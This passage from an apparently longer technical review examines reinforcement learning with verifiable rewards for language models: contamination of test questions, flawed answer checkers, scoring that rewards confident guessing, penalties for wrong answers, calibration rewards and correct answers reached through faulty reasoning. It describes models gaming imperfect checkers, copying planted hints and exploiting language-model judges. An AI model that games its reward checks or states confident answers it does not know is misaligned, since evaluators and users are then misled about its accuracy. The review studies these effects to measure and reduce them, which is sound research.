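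Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same tendency in a much simpler setting, a choice between two actions with equal expected reward. GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE behaved as expected. The bias can therefore occur without a language model or leaked test questions.

Whether training raises accuracy depends on which habits it strengthens. Shao's team point to the habit of writing Python code as part of the reasoning, although the model could not run it. Before training, about 65% of responses included code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of responses without code. After training, over 90% included code. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, raising the share to 90% would have increased overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%, and raising it to 100% would have increased it to 60.9%. More frequent use of code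 can therefore explain, on its own, at most 11.5 points of the 21.4-point gain.

Memorised test questions are another possible explanation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, neither model could do this for any problem. This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen many MATH-500 problems before.

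Wu and colleagues tested whether memorisation explains the effect of random rewards by generating new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, while random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains. But these problems are a different kind from those in MATH-500, as well as being new, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers because exact matches on long decimals were too rare. The result supports the contamination explanation without ruling out the others. Shao's results on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, also support the contamination explanation. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that test, while the other rewards changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

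*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination account, arguing that its own training datasets are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That argument concerns training questions, whereas Wu's team examined test questions, and a list of sources may not show copies elsewhere on the web.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) poses a stronger challenge. It reports training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The result changed sharply when the prompts also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and give the answer in a set format. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. These prompts contained no real question that could trigger a memorised solution. The instruction may instead have brought out useful habits, including the answer format, that random updates then reinforced.

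These explanations are compatible. The update limit can explain why an uninformative reward changes the model, and that change may strengthen the model's habits of using a particular format, writing code or recalling memorised solutions. How much each factor contributes is unsettled and probably differs between models.

### Choosing an independent check

The simplest remedy is to evaluate with a second checker, but it must make different mistakes from the one used in training. Suppose the training checker accepts 100 wrong responses. A second checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers at random would reject about 95 of them, so its score would be lower than the training checker's. If it has the same flaw as the training checker, it would accept all 100 and the two scores would agree. The second checker's error rate on wrong responses that the training checker accepts therefore matters more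 than its overall error rate.

Separately written checkers can still share a flaw. The MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero extractors come from different projects, yet both measured the same 30.6-point gain in Lyu's example because both read only the last box. Adding more language-model judges may also help less than expected. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine leading judges overlap so much that they provide only about two independent votes. It is better to pair a box-reading extractor with a method that finds answers anywhere in the text, and to have people read a sample as well.

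Running the independent check throughout training shows when the two scores diverge. A small sample can be enough because both checkers score the same responses. If the training checker wrongly accepts 10% of responses and makes no other errors, a sample of 200 estimates the gap with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

A format-only baseline, trained on a reward for using the box or tags, shows how large a gain is possible without rewarding correct answers. In Shao's experiment, it accounted for 13.8 of the 29.1 points. But the small GSM8K experiment shows that this baseline can mislead. If the format reward reduces accuracy, the baseline's final score will understate the gain from better formatting. Re-scoring the original responses avoids that problem and requires no further training.

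Fresh test questions remove the advantage of memorised answers, which a second checker would accept because they are correct. But fresh questions don't fix flaws in the checker, so an evaluation needs both new questions and an independent checker.

Others can run these checks if researchers name the extractor and publish the prompts and every response. Lyu also recommends reporting how often the extractor finds an answer in the untrained model's responses. If that rate is low, researchers know before training that much of a later gain could come from changes in format.

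## Guessing and faulty reasoning under a matched reward

If the checker makes no mistakes and the same exact-match score serves as both reward and metric, training raises the share of correct final answers. But exact match doesn't reward a model for admitting when it doesn't know an answer or for reaching its answers by sound steps, which people also want.

### Why a guess always pays

An answer with probability *c* of being right has an expected exact-match score of *c*, while "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is only 5% sure of William IV's date of death therefore gains 0.05 on average by naming a date.

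Abstaining becomes worthwhile only if wrong answers cost something. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*k*. The expected score for answering is

*c* − *k*(1 − *c*),

which is positive only if *c* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To put this threshold at a chosen confidence *t*, set *t* = *k*/(1 + *k*) and solve for the penalty:

*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

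| Probability of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose this formula for scoring benchmarks. (They print a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but that corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

The same threshold appears in GRPO. Suppose a group of eight responses has two right answers, two wrong ones and four abstentions, which score 0. With a penalty of 3, the mean reward is (2 − 6)/8 = −0.5, so the abstentions are above average and training makes them more likely. With no penalty, the mean is 0.25, and training discourages abstentions as much as wrong answers. In general, an abstention has a positive advantage when the share of attempts that are right is below *t*.

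### The argument that scoring sustains confident errors

Kalai's team first argue that a model will make some errors after pretraining, no matter how people score it later. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

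Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions. Kalai and colleagues think it often doesn't, because developers tune models to do well on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine scored answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

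Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest. A second model gives the same 60 answers, guesses on the other 40 and gets 4 of them right. The second model scores higher on exact match, 64 to 60. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it would score 64 − 3 × 36 = −44.

They think adding another test for invented answers would do little while the main benchmarks still score the second model higher. They want those benchmarks to penalise wrong answers and to state the threshold *t* in each question's instructions. Without a stated threshold, no single model is best at every value of *t*, because a cautious model loses when *t* is low and a bold one loses when *t* is high.

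Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A date that is one day off scores the same as one that is a century off, and a hedged reply such as "sometime in autumn" does not fit clearly into any of the three. The proof also covers only what a model should do to maximise its score, so training experiments are needed to determine how much of the overconfidence in real models comes from scoring.

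### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *TruthRL*, using GRPO. One reward treated abstentions as wrong answers. The other gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at *t* = 0.5. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and graded the answers with a language model instead of exact match. The table gives averages over four test sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved documents.

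| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of reference answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Penalty for wrong answers | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The binary reward eliminated nearly all abstentions, as expected from Kalai's argument. Imitation did too, even though it uses no score, because the reference answers never include "I don't know". Binary scoring is therefore enough to produce near-constant guessing, but it isn't the only cause.

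Compared with the binary reward, the penalty reduced wrong answers by 28.9 points and right answers by 7.8 points. The model trained on the binary reward is better only if the deduction for a wrong answer is less than 7.8/28.9 = 0.27 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.21. Wei's team also tested a Qwen model, and ran both models without retrieval. In all four combinations of model and retrieval setting, the penalty lowered plain accuracy by 5.7 to 10.3 points relative to the binary reward, and in three of them accuracy ended below that of the untrained model.

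They also varied the reward for abstaining. With rewards of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an abstention reward of 0.5 is equivalent to a penalty of 3, because subtracting 0.5 from all three values and doubling them gives 0 for abstaining, 1 for right and −3 for wrong. GRPO's normalisation cancels such shifts and rescaling, so each abstention reward corresponds to a threshold. The table shows the results on CRAG, with penalised scores calculated from the reported rates.

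| Threshold in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at *t* = 0.5 | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary reward) | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 | −58.2 |
| 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The matched reward gives the best result on plain accuracy and at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. At 0.25, where the penalty is one-third, the model trained for 0.5 scores slightly higher than the matched one (50.1 against 48.7), but with one result per reward, this gap is weak evidence of a real difference. Matching therefore worked more reliably here than in the comparisons of exact match with F1. Still, the best score at *t* = 0.75 is 3.1 out of 100, barely above the 0 a model would get by always abstaining.

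The abstentions were mostly appropriate. On a subset of CRAG that almost no method could answer, the model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained on the binary reward was wrong almost every time.

Training a model to abstain by imitating examples transferred badly to GSM8K. Using a method called R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question, changed the target answer to "I don't know" if all of them were wrong, and fine-tuned on the result. This model abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K problems. The model trained with the penalty abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right, compared with 83.0% before training.

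### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

A model can also answer every question and say how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with a method called RLCR. The model writes an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and the reward is

EM − (*q* − EM)².

The second term is the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability *c* of being right, the expected reward works out to

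*c*² − (*q* − *c*)².

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *c*, the probability that the answer is correct. It then equals *c*², which grows with *c*, so the model should still give the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.09 if the model states a confidence of 0.3, and −0.40 if it claims certainty. RLCR therefore doesn't discourage guessing, but a reader can use the stated confidence to discard guesses.

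Some measures of calibration are unsafe to add to the reward. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and an honest confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which would earn 0.

Damani's team trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and checked its answers by exact string match. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and for two-thirds of the questions the team removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten bins by confidence.

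| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Exact match | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA was 0.9 points lower with RLCR than with the exact-match reward. In a second experiment, on mathematics, accuracy was 0.2 points lower with RLCR (72.7% against 72.9%), but calibration error was also lower (0.10 against 0.26).

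Training with the exact-match reward lowered calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model gave more right answers. The 0.37 is exactly the share of answers it got wrong, which is the error it would have if it claimed 100% confidence every time. The same is true of the 0.46 error on the other tests. The model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

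RLCR's error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large. The missing paragraphs may also have made calibration easy to learn on HotpotQA, since a model can often detect that the text lacks a fact needed to answer.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that reinforcement learning itself makes models overconfident, because PPO and GRPO keep moving probability towards any response with a positive advantage, however small, until the model is nearly certain. Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning reduced Qwen3-4B's average calibration error over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034. The fine-tuning data covered the same tasks and included examples of the model judging its own answers, so ordinary fine-tuning might help less.

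Damani's results show that GRPO can produce well-calibrated confidence if the reward depends on calibration. This doesn't contradict the account by Xie and colleagues, who measure confidence from the model's token probabilities. Damani's method, RLCR, rewards the calibration of a confidence score that the model writes down, so the token probabilities could still become too extreme.

### Right answers from wrong steps

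A response to the milk problem might compute 68 − 18 as 40, then add 40, 68 and 82 and get 200 instead of 190. The two mistakes cancel, so the response reaches the correct answer, 616, and earns full reward.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* argues that training on answers alone still improves reasoning on average. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, β the same probability for unsound reasoning, and *s* the share of responses with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

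sound: (1 − *s*)(α − β)/σ

unsound: −*s*(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative. With *s* = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, they are +0.70 and −0.70. However, an unsound response that happens to reach 616 gets +0.90, the same as a perfect solution. The reward discourages unsound reasoning only because it usually fails. On a four-option multiple-choice question, even random guessing gives a β of 0.25, so the pressure towards sound reasoning is weaker.

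To test the idea, the paper introduces CoT-Pass@K, which counts a question as solved only if at least one of *k* responses has both a right answer and sound, complete reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO scored higher than the base model at every *k* up to 1,024, and its reasoning began to improve early in training. On this view, base models catch up on ordinary pass@k partly because they reach right answers through faulty reasoning.

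In Yue and colleagues' study, however, lucky answers explain little of the base model's success on the GSM8K questions it rarely solved. It found at least one solution with correct reasoning for nearly all of them. This may not hold on harder tests. The new metric also requires complete reasoning, so a base model can fail by skipping steps it could have written out. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from fuller explanations.

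The digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues shows that the theorem doesn't guarantee better reasoning. If the last two digits are treated as the final answer and the earlier ones as the working, α was 1 at the start, and β was 0.43 because copied hints made up 30 of the 70 percentage points of unsound responses. The theorem's condition held, but copying still displaced almost all the correct work, because the theorem describes only the average unsound response. The experiment is little evidence of how often this problem arises, since the model had been fine-tuned beforehand to copy hints.

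### Changing the metric or letting the reward differ

A developer who wants fewer confident errors can change the metric first and then match the reward to it. Wei's team trained one Llama model with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers and another with the binary reward. Under a score with the same penalty, the first averages 25.6 and the second 4.5. Under plain accuracy, the first scores 7.8 points lower than the second. A developer who switches alone therefore drops on shared leaderboards, which is why Kalai and colleagues propose changing the benchmarks.

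The alternative is to keep exact match as the metric and accept a reward that differs from it. This has little downside if the added term leaves the best answer unchanged, as in RLCR. An evaluator can then report exact match and also compute a penalised score for any *t*, by treating answers with a stated confidence below *t* as abstentions. But the penalised scores depend on how well calibrated the stated confidence is, and calibration was much worse on unfamiliar tests.

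Another option is to keep the exact-match reward unchanged and train a second model to predict which answers are right. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, this gave a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and matched RLCR's 0.10 on mathematics, but it required running two 7-billion-parameter models.

For reasoning, changing the metric first is harder because someone or something has to judge the steps. Wei and colleagues tried adding a reward for reasoning quality and found that their simple three-valued reward generally worked better. The model can also learn to exploit a judge used as a reward. Until judges are more reliable, it seems safer to train on answers alone and report reasoning quality separately.
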